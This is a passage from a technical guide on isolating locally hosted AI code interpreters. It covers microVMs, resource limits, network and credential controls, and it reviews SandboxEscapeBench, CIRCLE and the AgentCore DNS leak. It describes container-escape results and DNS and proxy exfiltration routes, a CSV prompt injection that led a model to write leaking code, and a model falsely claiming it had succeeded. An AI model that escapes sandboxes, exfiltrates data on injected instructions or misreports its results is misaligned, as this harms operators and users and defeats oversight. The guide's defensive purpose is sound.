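Code that exploits a flaw in a microVM's own Linux kernel gains control of only that microVM. To reach the host, it would need another flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, or in the virtual devices that stand in for real hardware. MITRE considers containers the weaker form of isolation because an operating system kernel usually gives attackers more to exploit than a hypervisor does.

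Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, leaves out most virtual devices to reduce this risk further. According to Anthropic, it can start a microVM in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, not counting the memory for the Linux system inside and for the data. Anthropic still rates the overhead of virtual machines as high overall, and cautions that they aren't automatically safer than gVisor.

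The setup work is probably the larger burden for a small operator. Firecracker runs only on Linux hosts with hardware virtualization, which many rented cloud servers don't provide. The operator also has to prepare a Linux kernel and a disk image for the microVM, and set up a way to move code and files in and out.

E2B runs each customer's sandbox in a Firecracker microVM and publishes its infrastructure code for anyone who wants to host it themselves. In smolagents, a developer can switch from the restricted local executor to E2B by changing one setting. However, the hosted version sends the user's files to E2B's servers, which makes it a poor fit for someone who chose a local interpreter for privacy.

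Even the strongest sandbox can expose the host through the results it returns. smolagents can transfer Python objects between the sandbox and the controller in pickle format, which can run code when a program loads it. Hugging Face turns pickle off by default for its remote executors and warns developers to enable it only if they fully trust the environment where the code runs. An operator who needs a sandbox doesn't have that trust, so results should come back as plain data such as text, numbers and images.

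### When the sandbox doesn't start

A sandbox can fail to start for mundane reasons, such as a missing package or a Linux distribution that restricts namespaces. The software then either refuses to run the code or runs it without protection, depending on what its developers chose.

In its default "auto" mode, OpenAI4S tests the sandbox at startup and, if the test fails, reports the problem but continues. In "enforce" mode, it doesn't start if the test fails. OpenAI4S can also have a language model check the code. It rejects the code if it can't read the model's verdict, but lets the code through if the call to the model fails, as it would during an outage at the model's provider.

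llamafile, a program from Mozilla.ai that packages a model as a single file, also only warns. According to *Security*, a page of its documentation, its sandboxing functions do nothing on macOS, Windows and older versions of Linux, and llamafile makes a note of this in its log. Huynh chose the stricter approach for llm-sandbox's two experimental Windows modes, which never fall back to running code without a sandbox.

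Documentation can also lead users to run code without isolation, as a silent fallback does. In late 2025, Gradion AI's user guide stated that sandboxing didn't work with ipybox on Linux and suggested running ipybox in Docker or setting `sandbox=False`. Someone who chose the second option would have had a working interpreter with no isolation. For anyone using a later version on Linux, testing the sandbox is safer than assuming that the setting works.

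Refusing to start is a better default than showing a warning for any interpreter that runs unattended or serves other people. Nobody may look at a server's log for months, while a refusal is annoying only once, on the day of installation. There is a case for warnings in a research tool, because it will lose users if it refuses to start on many people's computers, and someone at the screen can read the message and decide.

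The controller can enforce this itself. Before it sends any of the model's code, it can run a check like this one in the new kernel:

```python
import os

def sandbox_problems():
    with open("/proc/self/status") as f:
        status = dict(line.split(":\t", 1) for line in f if ":\t" in line)
    checks = {
        "runs as root": os.getuid() == 0,
        "has capabilities": int(status["CapEff"], 16) != 0,
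        "can gain privileges": int(status["NoNewPrivs"]) != 1,
        "has no seccomp filter": int(status["Seccomp"]) != 2,
        "can change the image": not os.statvfs("/").f_flag & os.ST_RDONLY,
    }
    return [name for name, failed in checks.items() if failed]
```

With the Docker command above, the list should be empty, and the controller should stop if it isn't. The check has to run before any other code in the kernel, because that code could change what these functions return. It doesn't cover mounted folders, which the operator has to review separately.

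### Scoring a sandbox

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which its developers published in March 2026, tries to make sandbox products comparable. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes how it works. It splits a sandbox into seven layers: isolation of the running code, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. Each layer gets a score for strength:

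| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing enforces the rule |
| 1 | the code can ignore the rule |
| 2 | software enforces the rule, but an operator could reconfigure it |
| 3 | the operating system's core enforces the rule, and the process can't undo it |
| 4 | the thing to protect doesn't exist inside the sandbox |

On the first layer, namespaces and seccomp score 3 and a microVM scores 4. The scale helps identify weak designs, such as a network rule that the code can ignore, but it's less useful for spotting a badly configured container. A container with a dangerous folder mounted still uses namespaces, so it can still score 3.

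The project has scored 26 products, but nearly all the scores are based on documentation rather than tests. It also provides a test program that operators can run in their own sandbox, and the results are more informative than a published score for someone else's setup.

Coder's chief executive also tried to score a sandbox that two OpenAI models had escaped during an evaluation, but lacked the information to score most of it. OpenAI had called the environment "highly isolated" without saying how it was isolated, and its public account didn't cover resource limits or file access.

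### SandboxEscapeBench

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models can get out of containers that have known weaknesses. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, built a benchmark of 18 tasks called SandboxEscapeBench. In each task, they ran a container inside a virtual machine, planted one weakness, and put a file containing secret text on the virtual machine's disk. A model succeeded if it submitted the exact text.

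The model could run commands in the container, as root in most tasks. It was told to escape, but not which weakness was present. Each model made five attempts at every task, using up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others checked the ratings.

The best models of 2025 were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had similar results:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Estimated time for an expert | Successful attempts, each model |
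|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | up to 30 minutes | nearly all |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% |
| 4 and 5 | 5 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | none |

The first row follows from the overall success rates, which were 50% for GPT-5 and 49% for Claude Opus 4.5. They succeeded on 40% of the middle tasks and none of the hardest, so they must have succeeded almost every time on the easy ones. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so retrying is cheap.

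gpt-oss-120b succeeded in 16% of attempts, which may reassure people who run it locally. It also gave up early in 80% of its failures, and in two-thirds of them it falsely claimed success. But the result belongs to one model from 2025, and an operator can replace the model in an afternoon without touching the sandbox. It would be a mistake to choose the isolation to suit the weaker model.

Results improved quickly in 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, less than five months after releasing Claude Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. It failed in 14 attempts, about one in six, and the sandbox had crashed each time. The newer models had 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the earlier budget, so not all of the improvement comes from the models, though an attacker can also buy more tokens.

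Every container in the benchmark had a planted weakness, so the results don't show how often a model could escape from a patched, well-configured one. They also don't show how often a model would try to escape without being told to, or whether it would succeed under monitoring. The planted flaws were all publicly known, so a perfect score isn't evidence that a model can discover new ones in container software. This doesn't prove that containers are safe, since Marchand and colleagues cite other work in which AI systems found unknown flaws in real programs.

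For an operator, the practical lesson is that a capable model will find a common configuration mistake if there is one. These are the main classes to avoid, most of which the benchmark includes:

- privileged mode, which switches off most of a container's restrictions at once
- access to Docker's control socket from inside the container
- writable system folders from the host
- extra capabilities, which people often add because some program failed without them
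- a shared process list, which lets the container see the host's running programs
- overly broad permissions in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers on many machines
- outdated container software or an outdated Linux kernel
- default passwords on services that the container can reach

The last item comes from the benchmark's development, when the researchers discovered that models had found four unintended ways out. Two of these relied on default login details in the surrounding virtual machine. The Docker command above avoids all the configuration mistakes on the list, but only regular updates deal with outdated software.

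### The case for a virtual machine

Marchand and colleagues report a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the government on computer security, that standard containers are generally not a strong enough security boundary on their own. The NCSC recommends a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded network access and other privileges. The benchmark also ran its container inside a virtual machine, so an escape from the container didn't endanger the researchers' computers.

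LexisNexis (2024) describes the NCSC's February 2024 container guidance as advice to businesses, particularly those using the cloud. A company that lets customers or hundreds of employees run code on a shared server should follow the recommendation, because such a server attracts deliberate attacks and a single flaw in the Linux kernel could expose everyone's data.

Someone who runs an interpreter alone on a laptop faces less risk, and the most likely problem is a mistake by the model. A container configured like the one above, with regular updates, is a reasonable choice for analysing one's own spreadsheets. It is less suitable when the files come from strangers, because they may contain injected instructions, or when the model works for hours without supervision. The possible loss is also larger than it seems, because a personal laptop often holds years of documents and saved logins.

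On macOS and Windows, Docker Desktop runs its Linux containers inside a virtual machine. Its default settings usually give that machine access to the user's home folder, so code that escaped the container could still reach personal files. Users can quickly limit file sharing to a single project folder in the settings. On Linux, the ordinary Docker engine uses the host's own Linux kernel, so a user who wants the extra layer of a virtual machine has to set one up and install Docker inside it.

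## Limits on time, memory, disk and processes

A sandbox that hides every private file on the host can still let code use all the host's memory. According to Docker's *Resource constraints*, a container has no limits on memory or processor time by default, so the operator has to set them. Code that exceeds these limits is usually a normal analysis with a small mistake, and rarely an attack.

### How ordinary code exhausts a machine

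Suppose a user uploads 50,000 sales and 20,000 customer records and asks for one combined table. The model writes:

```python
merged = sales.merge(customers)
```

Without further instructions, pandas matches rows on every column name that the two tables share. One file labels the customer number `customer` and the other `customer_id`, so the only shared name is `region`. pandas therefore pairs each sale with every customer in the same region. With five regions of equal size, ten columns and 8 bytes per value, this gives:

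- 10,000 sales × 4,000 customers = 40 million rows per region
- 5 regions × 40 million = 200 million rows
- 200 million rows × 80 bytes = 16 GB

The two original tables take about 3 MB, and the table the user wanted would take about 4 MB. pandas also needs working memory while it builds the result. The model can prevent the mistake by adding `validate="many_to_one"`, which makes pandas raise an error if the second table repeats a key. An operator can ask for this in the system prompt but can't rely on the model to do it every time.

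An endless loop keeps one processor core busy but may do no other damage. If it appends to a list on each pass, it also fills the memory, and if it writes to a log file, it fills the disk. At 200 bytes per line and 500,000 lines per second, the log grows by 100 MB per second, or 3 GB within a 30-second time limit.

Each worker process adds to the memory and threads that parallel code uses. Python's `multiprocessing.Pool()` normally starts one worker per core, and it counts the host's cores even if the container is limited to two. On a 16-core computer, 16 workers that each copy a 500 MB table need 8 GB of memory. NumPy, which pandas uses for calculations, relies on libraries that often start one thread per core as well. If all 16 workers do this, 256 threads compete for the processor.

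Each of these problems needs its own limit:

| What happens | Limit | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| a join multiplies rows | memory, with no swap | control group |
| a loop never ends | elapsed time | controller |
| code prints without end | amount of output | controller |
| a log file keeps growing | storage of a fixed size | file system |
| a pool starts too many workers | memory and number of processes | control group |
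| a library starts a thread per core | number of threads | environment variable and control group |
| a user leaves without closing the chat | idle time | controller or Jupyter Server |

The time limit should measure elapsed time rather than processor time, because code that waits forever for a reply uses almost no processor time.

### Control groups

Limits set within Python are weak. Python's `resource` module can cap the memory of each process, but 16 workers capped at 2 GB each can still use 32 GB together. A timer inside the process may not fire until a long calculation in a C library ends, and the code being timed can cancel the timer. Counting operations, as Hugging Face's restricted executor does, doesn't help with the join, which is a single operation.

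A control group is a set of processes whose combined use of resources the Linux kernel measures and limits. A new process starts in its parent's group, so code can't get around a limit by starting more processes. Docker creates a group for each container and translates its options into the group's settings, which the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* defines:

| Docker option | Setting | What happens at the limit |
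|---|---|---|
| `--memory` | `memory.max` | the Linux kernel kills a process in the group |
| `--memory-swap` | `memory.swap.max` | no more memory moves to disk |
| `--cpus` | `cpu.max` | all processes in the group pause briefly |
| `--pids-limit` | `pids.max` | new processes and threads fail to start |

In an ordinary container, the code can read these settings but not change them.

The process limit also counts threads, which can cause puzzling failures. On a 64-core server, two numerical libraries that each start one thread per core would exceed a limit of 100 within a single process, and an ordinary import could fail. Setting the environment variable `OMP_NUM_THREADS` to 2 prevents this with most such libraries.

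Limiting threads also helps avoid pauses caused by the processor limit. With `--cpus 2`, a container gets 200 milliseconds of processor time every 100 milliseconds. Sixteen busy threads use this up in 12.5 milliseconds, and then everything in the container stops for the remaining 87.5, including the part of the kernel that responds to the controller. Two threads get the same processor time without the pauses.

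### How swap undermines a memory limit

The Docker command in the previous section sets `--memory 2g` but has no setting for swap, the disk space that Linux uses as slow extra memory. If the host has swap, Docker then lets the container use up to 2 GB of it as well, so the real limit is 4 GB. The `--memory-swap` option sets the total of memory and swap, so adding `--memory-swap 2g` leaves the container no swap. On hosts that can't enforce a swap limit, `docker info` shows a warning.

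Swap also hides memory shortages. With a 2 GB memory limit, a run that needs 3 GB continues by moving data to and from the disk, perhaps so slowly that it reaches the time limit. The controller then reports a timeout, which misleads the model about the cause. The disk traffic slows down every other session on the host. It is usually better to kill the run at the memory limit and report the reason.

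Linux also has a softer limit, `memory.high`. Linux sharply slows a group that exceeds this limit but never kills its processes for doing so. The Linux kernel documentation recommends it where an outside program watches the group and can step in. A controller could set it a little below the hard limit and interrupt the run when the slowdown begins, which might preserve the variables. `docker run` has no option for `memory.high`, so the operator would have to set it separately.

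### Disk space, output and forgotten kernels

Files in temporary storage held in memory count towards the memory limit. If the code fills the 500 MB `/tmp` from the earlier command, Python has only 1.5 GB left. Restarting the kernel doesn't empty `/tmp`, so the new kernel may start with less memory available than the old one did.

The writable `/output` folder in that command has no limit at all and can fill the host's disk. One remedy is a disk quota, which many Linux file systems support. Another is to give each chat a small file system of its own, which the operator creates before starting the container:

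```bash
fallocate -l 1G /srv/chat-42.img
mkfs.ext4 -q -F /srv/chat-42.img
mount -o loop,nosuid,nodev /srv/chat-42.img /srv/chat-42/output
chown 10001:10001 /srv/chat-42/output
```

When the 1 GB runs out, Python gets an ordinary "no space left" error, and the model can react to it.

Docker can also fill the disk, because by default it stores a copy of everything a container prints, with no size limit. In the earlier setup, all results pass through the container's standard output, so a run that prints endlessly also keeps writing to the host's disk. The option `--log-driver none` stops Docker from storing this copy and doesn't affect the controller's own log of submitted code.

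Jupyter Server's *Config file and command line options* lists a default output limit of 1 MB per second, averaged over three seconds. This protects a browser from a sudden burst of output, but it would still allow up to 30 MB in a 30-second run, and it doesn't apply to direct connections to the kernel. The controller therefore needs its own cap, and it can interrupt a run that reaches it. If no client is connected, the server by default stores output in memory until one reconnects, so operators who allow long unattended runs should turn this buffering off.

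A background process can keep running past the time limit on a run and may survive a kernel restart. The control group's limits still apply to it. Only stopping the whole container is certain to end it, so containers also need a maximum lifetime.

An idle kernel uses little processor time but keeps all its tables in memory. Jupyter Server can remove idle kernels, but this feature is off by default. When turned on, it skips kernels that are busy or have a connected client, so a controller that keeps its connection open would prevent removal indefinitely. 2i2c, an organisation that runs Jupyter services for research and education, documents a configuration that checks every five minutes and removes kernels after an hour without activity, even if a client is connected. Keeping the exception for busy kernels makes sense, because a long calculation may be legitimate and the time limit already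 stops those that are not.

### What happens when the system kills a kernel

Suppose the model's faulty join runs in a container with 2 GB of memory and no swap:

1. The controller sends the code, and the kernel publishes `busy` and `execute_input` as usual.
2. pandas asks for memory. Linux usually grants such requests immediately and counts the memory only when the program writes to it, so Python doesn't raise an error.
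3. pandas fills in the rows until the group reaches 2 GB. The Linux kernel tries to free some memory, for example by dropping cached files, but can't free enough.
4. The Linux kernel's out-of-memory killer chooses a process in the group, usually the largest, and ends it with a signal that Python can't catch.
5. No `error`, `execute_reply` or `idle` arrives, and all the variables are gone.

The second step has one exception. If the code requests more memory than the whole host could provide, Linux may refuse the request. Python then raises a `MemoryError`, and the Jupyter kernel and its variables survive.

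The minimal interpreter detects the kernel's death within about a second by checking whether the process still exists. nbclient, Jupyter's library for running whole notebooks from a program, has a separate error for dead kernels. jellycell, another open-source notebook runner, checks for the process after a timeout to distinguish a hung kernel from a crashed one. This check shows the controller only that the process has ended, not that memory was the cause. Jupyter Server then starts a new kernel by default, but the restart doesn't identify the cause either.

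The control group records the cause. Its file `memory.events` contains a counter called `oom_kill`, the number of processes in the group that an out-of-memory killer has ended. The controller can read it before and after each run:

```python
def memory_kills(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        return int(dict(line.split() for line in f)["oom_kill"])
```

It should read the file on the host rather than rely on the bridge, and it should also check the counter after ordinary timeouts. By default, the out-of-memory killer ends one process rather than the whole group, and that process may be a worker in a pool. The Jupyter kernel then survives but can wait forever for the worker's result, which looks like an endless loop.

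Once the controller knows the cause, it can tell the model:

```
The system killed the kernel because it reached the 2 GB memory limit.
The kernel restarted. All variables and imports are gone.
Files in /output remain. Do not repeat the same code.
Check the number of rows a join will produce, or load fewer columns.
```

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar feedback for coding agents, including peak memory use and a suggestion to attempt less at once. Its tests replayed recorded memory use, so they don't show how well live models respond to such messages. However, its measurements do show the need for an explanation. In 136 of 144 recorded programming tasks, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. A model that doesn't know why its kernel died may rerun a join in the same way.

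Users also need an explanation when a run fails. Al Awad, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis*, describe a self-hostable system that limits each run with timeouts and quotas and turns errors into plain explanations. They accept that these restrictions make some tasks fail because they consider that better than unrestricted execution for people who may not notice a silent error.

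### A budget for a 32 GB computer

Suppose a small team shares a Linux computer with 32 GB of memory and 8 processor cores. It also runs gpt-oss-20b, which needs about 16 GB, on the processor. The memory could be divided like this:

| Use | Memory |
|---|---|
| the model | 16 GB |
| extra memory for long conversations | 2 GB |
| operating system, chat interface and controller | 4 GB |
| reserve | 2 GB |
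| kernels | 8 GB |

That leaves room for four kernels with 2 GB each, or two with 4 GB if the team's tables are large. A 2 GB kernel has roughly 1.3 GB for data once `/tmp` is full and Python and its libraries have taken about 200 MB. pandas often makes temporary copies, so a table of up to about 400 MB should fit comfortably. At 80 bytes per row, that is 5 million rows.

The other limits are partly a matter of judgement:

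| Resource | Each kernel | All four together |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, including `/tmp` | 2 GB, no swap | 8 GB |
| Processor | 2 cores | 4 cores, because only two runs start at once |
| Processes and threads | 100 | 400 |
| Files in `/output` | 1 GB | 4 GB |
| Time for one run | 30 seconds, or up to 10 minutes on request | |
| Idle time before removal | 30 minutes | |
| Lifetime of the container | 8 hours | |

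In the Docker command, these lines replace the one that sets memory, processor and process limits:

```bash
  --memory 2g --memory-swap 2g --cpus 2 --pids-limit 100 \
  --env OMP_NUM_THREADS=2 --env PYTHON_CPU_COUNT=2 \
  --log-driver none \
```

`PYTHON_CPU_COUNT` makes Python 3.13 and later report two cores, so a default pool starts two workers instead of eight. The bridge has to pass both variables to the kernel. When a fifth user arrives, the controller can remove the kernel that has been idle longest or ask the new user to wait.

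Reserving 2 GB for every kernel wastes memory most of the time. The coding agents that Zheng and colleagues measured used about 185 MB between tool calls and peaked at up to 2 to 4 GB, typically for a second or two. In the most extreme task, the peak was 15.4 times the average. Jupyter kernels differ somewhat because they keep loaded tables in memory between runs, but they also spend much of their time waiting for the model or the user.

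Allowing eight kernels instead of four, in the hope that they don't all peak together, would be too risky on this computer. Five kernels using 2 GB each would exceed their share of memory, and eight would use up the reserve and everything else. When the host runs out of memory, Linux can kill any process, and the largest is the model, so one user's join could end the service for everyone.

Large operators have better reasons to take this risk and better tools for managing it. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back a tool call until the host has enough free capacity. While the model is generating text, the system moves the idle sandbox's memory to disk, and brings it back before the next call. The system completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work as reserving the full amount for every sandbox. Swap is useful here because the sandbox isn't running while its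 memory moves.

The researchers also found that simpler ways of sharing a machine can change results. Tool calls with fewer resources took longer and varied more, and the final scores of agents that optimise code rose in some cases and fell in others. A slow join on a sales table gives the same answer as a fast one unless it exceeds the time limit.

The small team can also queue runs. If two runs are already in progress, the controller holds the third for a few seconds, and the model gets the result late, as it would from a slow tool. The controller should start counting the time limit only when the run begins.

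### CIRCLE: whether models refuse to exhaust a machine

An operator might hope that the model will decline requests that would overload the host. Chua (2025), in *Running in CIRCLE?*, tested this with seven models from OpenAI and Google, using the code interpreters that the two companies host. The benchmark, published in July 2025, has 1,260 prompts that aim to use up processor time, memory or disk space:

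| | Processor time | Memory | Disk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Indirect requests | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,200 |

A direct request simply describes the heavy task. An indirect one adds a plausible reason, such as adjusting the automatic scaling of a server. The indirect set consists of 60 tasks, each combined with 20 different reasons. GPT-4.1 then acted as the judge, sorting each response into one of six categories. This table combines two of them, requests for more details and offers of a safer alternative:

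| Model | Refused | Asked for details or offered an alternative | Wrong or simplified code | Completed the task | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 15.8% | 37.9% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 13.4% | 9.2% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 26.9% | 10.8% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 39.2% | 6.3% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
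| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 20.2% | 18.7% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 2.0% | 8.5% | 70.2% | 12.2% |

o4-mini refused most often, but still only about 90 of the 1,260 requests. The last two columns together show that the models ran code for the task in at least 45% to 85% of cases, depending on the model.

The evidence is weak for Chua's conclusion that indirect requests get past the models' defences more easily. o4-mini refused 7.4% of the indirect requests and almost none of the direct ones, whereas a successful disguise would reduce refusals. Chua also reports that, overall, direct requests led to more completed tasks and indirect ones to more timeouts, but the figures given for this match only Gemini 2.0 Flash. The set of direct requests is also so small that a single response changes its percentages by 1.7 points.

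It's also unclear how many of the requests a model should refuse. One direct prompt is to encode and decode an array repeatedly for 90 to 150 seconds, which could be an ordinary speed test. The prompts stay within the usual limits of hosted interpreters, such as 1 to 2 GB of memory, so completing one doesn't mean anything broke. A timeout isn't necessarily a failure either, because time limits are meant to stop long-running code. Google stops code after 30 seconds, which probably explains much of the Gemini models' high timeout rate.

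The labels are also uncertain. GPT-4.1 judged its own responses along with those of the other models. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed CIRCLE and 12 other sets of malicious coding requests and found that none reported a standard measure of agreement between judges on its refusal labels. It also warns against comparing refusal rates between benchmarks, because the requests and definitions differ too much.

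Nobody seems to have published CIRCLE results for newer models. Those models may well refuse more of the suspicious requests or write code that uses fewer resources, but more refusals wouldn't prevent the faulty join, because that request was reasonable and the code's need for 16 GB was unintended.

CIRCLE's public prompts are more useful to the operator of a local interpreter for testing its resource limits than for testing the model. The operator can run a sample on a spare machine and check whether the host stays responsive, other users' kernels survive, and the model receives the right explanation after each failure.

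## Network access, credentials and package installation

Limits on time and memory don't stop code from sending data away, because uploading a customer list takes less than a second and puts no strain on the host. The code does need outbound network access to do this, and the damage also depends on which credentials it can find. A case from Amazon shows that even running code in a microVM doesn't by itself restrict its network access or the credentials it can find.

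### How AgentCore's sandbox mode leaked data

AgentCore Code Interpreter is a hosted tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that runs model-written code for customers' agents. Each session gets its own Firecracker microVM. Customers choose from three network modes. Public mode allows full internet access. VPC mode connects the interpreter to a virtual private cloud, a private network that the customer sets up and controls. AWS originally described Sandbox mode as offering "complete isolation with no external access".

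The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that code in sandbox mode could not connect to outside websites but could still look up domain names, and those lookups can carry data.

Code that can look up website addresses can leak data even if a firewall blocks its direct connections. Programs find a website's numeric address through the domain name system (DNS). To look up `shop.example.com`, a program asks a nearby DNS server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't know the answer, it forwards the whole name to a server chosen by the owner of `example.com`. The program can make up the first part of the name, so if an attacker owns the domain, the code can put stolen data there and the resolver will deliver it. The answer comes back through the resolver and can carry instructions to the code.

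A domain name can have at most 253 characters, so one lookup can carry about 150 bytes of data. That is enough for a password or an access key, but a 3 MB table would take 20,000 lookups, which somebody watching the traffic might notice.

In BeyondTrust's demonstration, a prompt injection in a CSV file led the model to write the harmful code.

### A role that could read everything

AgentCore gives the code an IAM role, which is a set of AWS permissions with temporary credentials. The interpreter needs one to read files from S3, Amazon's storage service. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit allowed far more than this, with read access to all of the customer's S3 storage and full access to their DynamoDB databases and every password and key in Secrets Manager. Other open-source examples used the same role.

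The mistake is easy to make because AgentCore's other components can use the same role, and some of them need stored passwords, though an interpreter that draws charts does not. With the default role, one malicious CSV file could expose the company's whole customer database. A narrower role would have limited the attacker in the demonstration to little more than the uploaded file.

The extra permissions were a risk even though sandbox mode blocked connections to most AWS services. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* explains that if the role's credentials leave the sandbox, somebody elsewhere can use permissions that were useless inside it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, separately reported the lookup leak to AWS. It adds that customers who trusted the word "sandbox" often attached powerful roles that they would never have given to an interpreter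 with internet access.

### Amazon's reply and the later fix

BeyondTrust reported the leak in September 2025. AWS reproduced it, released a fix in November, withdrew it within about two weeks, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. Although AWS had rated the severity at 7.5 out of 10, it publicly described the service as "operating as expected", because the code needs DNS to find S3. AWS recommended VPC mode for customers who wanted complete isolation, and a DNS firewall to filter DNS lookups in that mode.

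The explanation is only half convincing. Customers did want S3 access, but finding S3 requires looking up only Amazon's own domain names. On April 15, 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings, AWS closed the leak in sandbox mode by drawing the same distinction.

Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested the modes eleven days later. In sandbox mode, lookups of outside names failed, and of the AWS services tested, the code could connect only to S3. In VPC mode, outside names still resolved even though the private network had no route to the internet, because AWS's standard resolver resolves any name. A customer who moved to VPC mode without adding a DNS firewall was therefore less protected against this leak than one who stayed in sandbox mode. Adding a firewall that allowed only Amazon's names stopped the outside lookups. The test showed that the path was open, but Gebala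 didn't set up a server to receive data and so didn't demonstrate a completed theft.

Code in sandbox mode may be able to send data out through S3 itself, since an attacker can rent storage there too. Gebala raises this possibility but didn't test it. The remedy is a role that can write only to the customer's own storage. AWS's documentation, *Resource management*, now describes this mode as having "limited external network access".

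### Network choices for a local interpreter

Someone who runs an interpreter locally has much the same choice:

| | No network | Allowlist through a proxy | Open access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops working | live data, remote databases, package downloads | every destination not on the list, and programs that can't use a proxy | nothing |
| What can still leak | whatever the code prints or saves for the user | also anything that an approved destination accepts or passes on | everything the code can read |
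| Internal services within reach | none | the proxy and any on the list | often the whole local network |
| Work for the operator | one Docker option | a proxy and a list to maintain | blocking internal addresses |

The best default for analysing uploaded files is no network access, because the analysis rarely needs anything from outside. Docker's `--network none` also cuts off DNS, which prevents the AgentCore leak.

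With an allowlist, the code's only route out is a proxy, a program that makes connections on its behalf and refuses any destination that isn't on the list. In Docker, the operator can create a closed network for each chat and connect an existing proxy container to it:

```bash
docker network create --internal \
  -o com.docker.network.bridge.gateway_mode_ipv4=isolated chat-42-net
docker network connect chat-42-net proxy
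```

The kernel's container then starts with these options instead of `--network none`:

```bash
  --network chat-42-net --env HTTPS_PROXY=http://proxy:3128 \
```

The `--internal` option removes the route to the internet, while the proxy keeps its own connection through a second network. The `isolated` setting, which requires Docker 28 or later, also stops the code from connecting to services on the host. The environment variable only gives Python the proxy's address. Code that ignores it cannot reach the internet, because there is no other route.

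The proxy also handles DNS lookups. The code sends it a hostname, and the proxy should check that name against the list before looking it up, since a lookup alone can leak data. Until 2024, Docker had a leak like AgentCore's because its built-in resolver forwarded lookups of outside names even from internal networks (CVE-2024-29018). An old Docker installation may still do this.

An allowlist can't control what approved destinations do with the data. If the list includes a code-hosting site so that the interpreter can download examples, the code may also be able to upload a customer table to an attacker's account on the same site. An ordinary proxy can read the site's name but not the content of an encrypted connection, so it can't distinguish that upload from a legitimate download.

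An approved server may pass data on even if it doesn't accept uploads. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a hosted tool for running code in isolation. Researchers at the startup AIR found that code could make an approved server send a request containing data to an attacker's server. They had no evidence that anyone had exploited this. According to AIR, Vercel was still working out how to fix it in October 2026. A shorter list of approved servers therefore gives code fewer ways to leak data, and each entry should have a reason to be there.

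### Internal addresses and metadata services

Code with unrestricted network access can usually reach the local network as well as the internet. It could reach the router's settings page or a model server without a password at home, or databases and file shares in an office. Users' code in Open WebUI's Jupyter container, for example, could read an internal service.

An operator who needs open internet access should at least block the private address ranges (`10.0.0.0/8`, `172.16.0.0/12` and `192.168.0.0/16`), the link-local range `169.254.0.0/16`, and their IPv6 equivalents. If a proxy does the blocking, it should check the IP address a domain name resolves to as well as the name itself, because the domain's owner can point it to an internal address.

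The last IPv4 range contains `169.254.169.254`, where most cloud providers run a metadata service that gives a virtual machine information about itself, often including the credentials for its role. A laptop has no such service, but an interpreter on a rented server can probably reach one.

Unit 42 found that AgentCore's metadata service returned the role's credentials in response to a simple request. AWS has since made newly deployed agents use a stricter version that requires a session token. The token helps when an attacker can only trick a web application into fetching an address. As Unit 42 points out, it gives little protection in a code interpreter, because the code can request the token too. Operators should block the kernel's access to the metadata service's address and, if possible, rent a server with no role attached.

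### Keeping credentials out of the kernel

Environment variables are another common place for access keys. The minimal interpreter passes only one variable to its kernel, and Docker doesn't copy the host's variables into a container. But operators often add a key because the code has to query a database. Unit 42 lists environment variables among the data that could have left AgentCore through DNS lookups.

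To see the variables' names without printing their values, an operator can run this in the kernel:

```python
import os
sorted(os.environ)
```

Settings files deserve a look too. The one for pip, Python's package installer, sometimes contains the password for a company's private package server.

Code that holds a key can also copy it. It is safer to keep the key outside the kernel and have another program make the request. Zhang and colleagues describe a suitable mechanism in OpenAI4S, the research agent from Peking University. Python code in the kernel can call a service on the host and pause until the result arrives. A dispatcher outside the kernel checks permissions and network rules, screens the returned content and keeps a record.

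This protects the key, but the code can still request any data the service will return. For a database, the operator should create a read-only account limited to the tables needed for analysis.

### Prebuilt images and live installation

A Python package runs with the same access as the model's own code, so the sandbox limits both equally. Packages still add a risk, because one can contain an attacker's code even when the user, the data and the model are all harmless.

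With a prebuilt image, the operator chooses the packages and installs them before any session starts. The interpreter can then work without a network. A requirements file can fix each package's version and checksum, so that pip rejects a file that has changed:

```bash
pip install --require-hashes --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
```

The `--only-binary` option stops pip from building packages from source, which can run a package's code during installation. The code can still run when the model's program imports the package. BeyondTrust counts more than 270 third-party packages in AgentCore and warns that a compromised one could open a connection to an attacker on import. Leaving out unused packages reduces this risk, as does waiting a week or two before adopting a new release, since others may find a problem in the meantime.

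The disadvantage is that the model's code sometimes imports a package that isn't installed. Listing the installed packages in the system prompt avoids many of these failures, and pandas can do much of what more specialised packages do.

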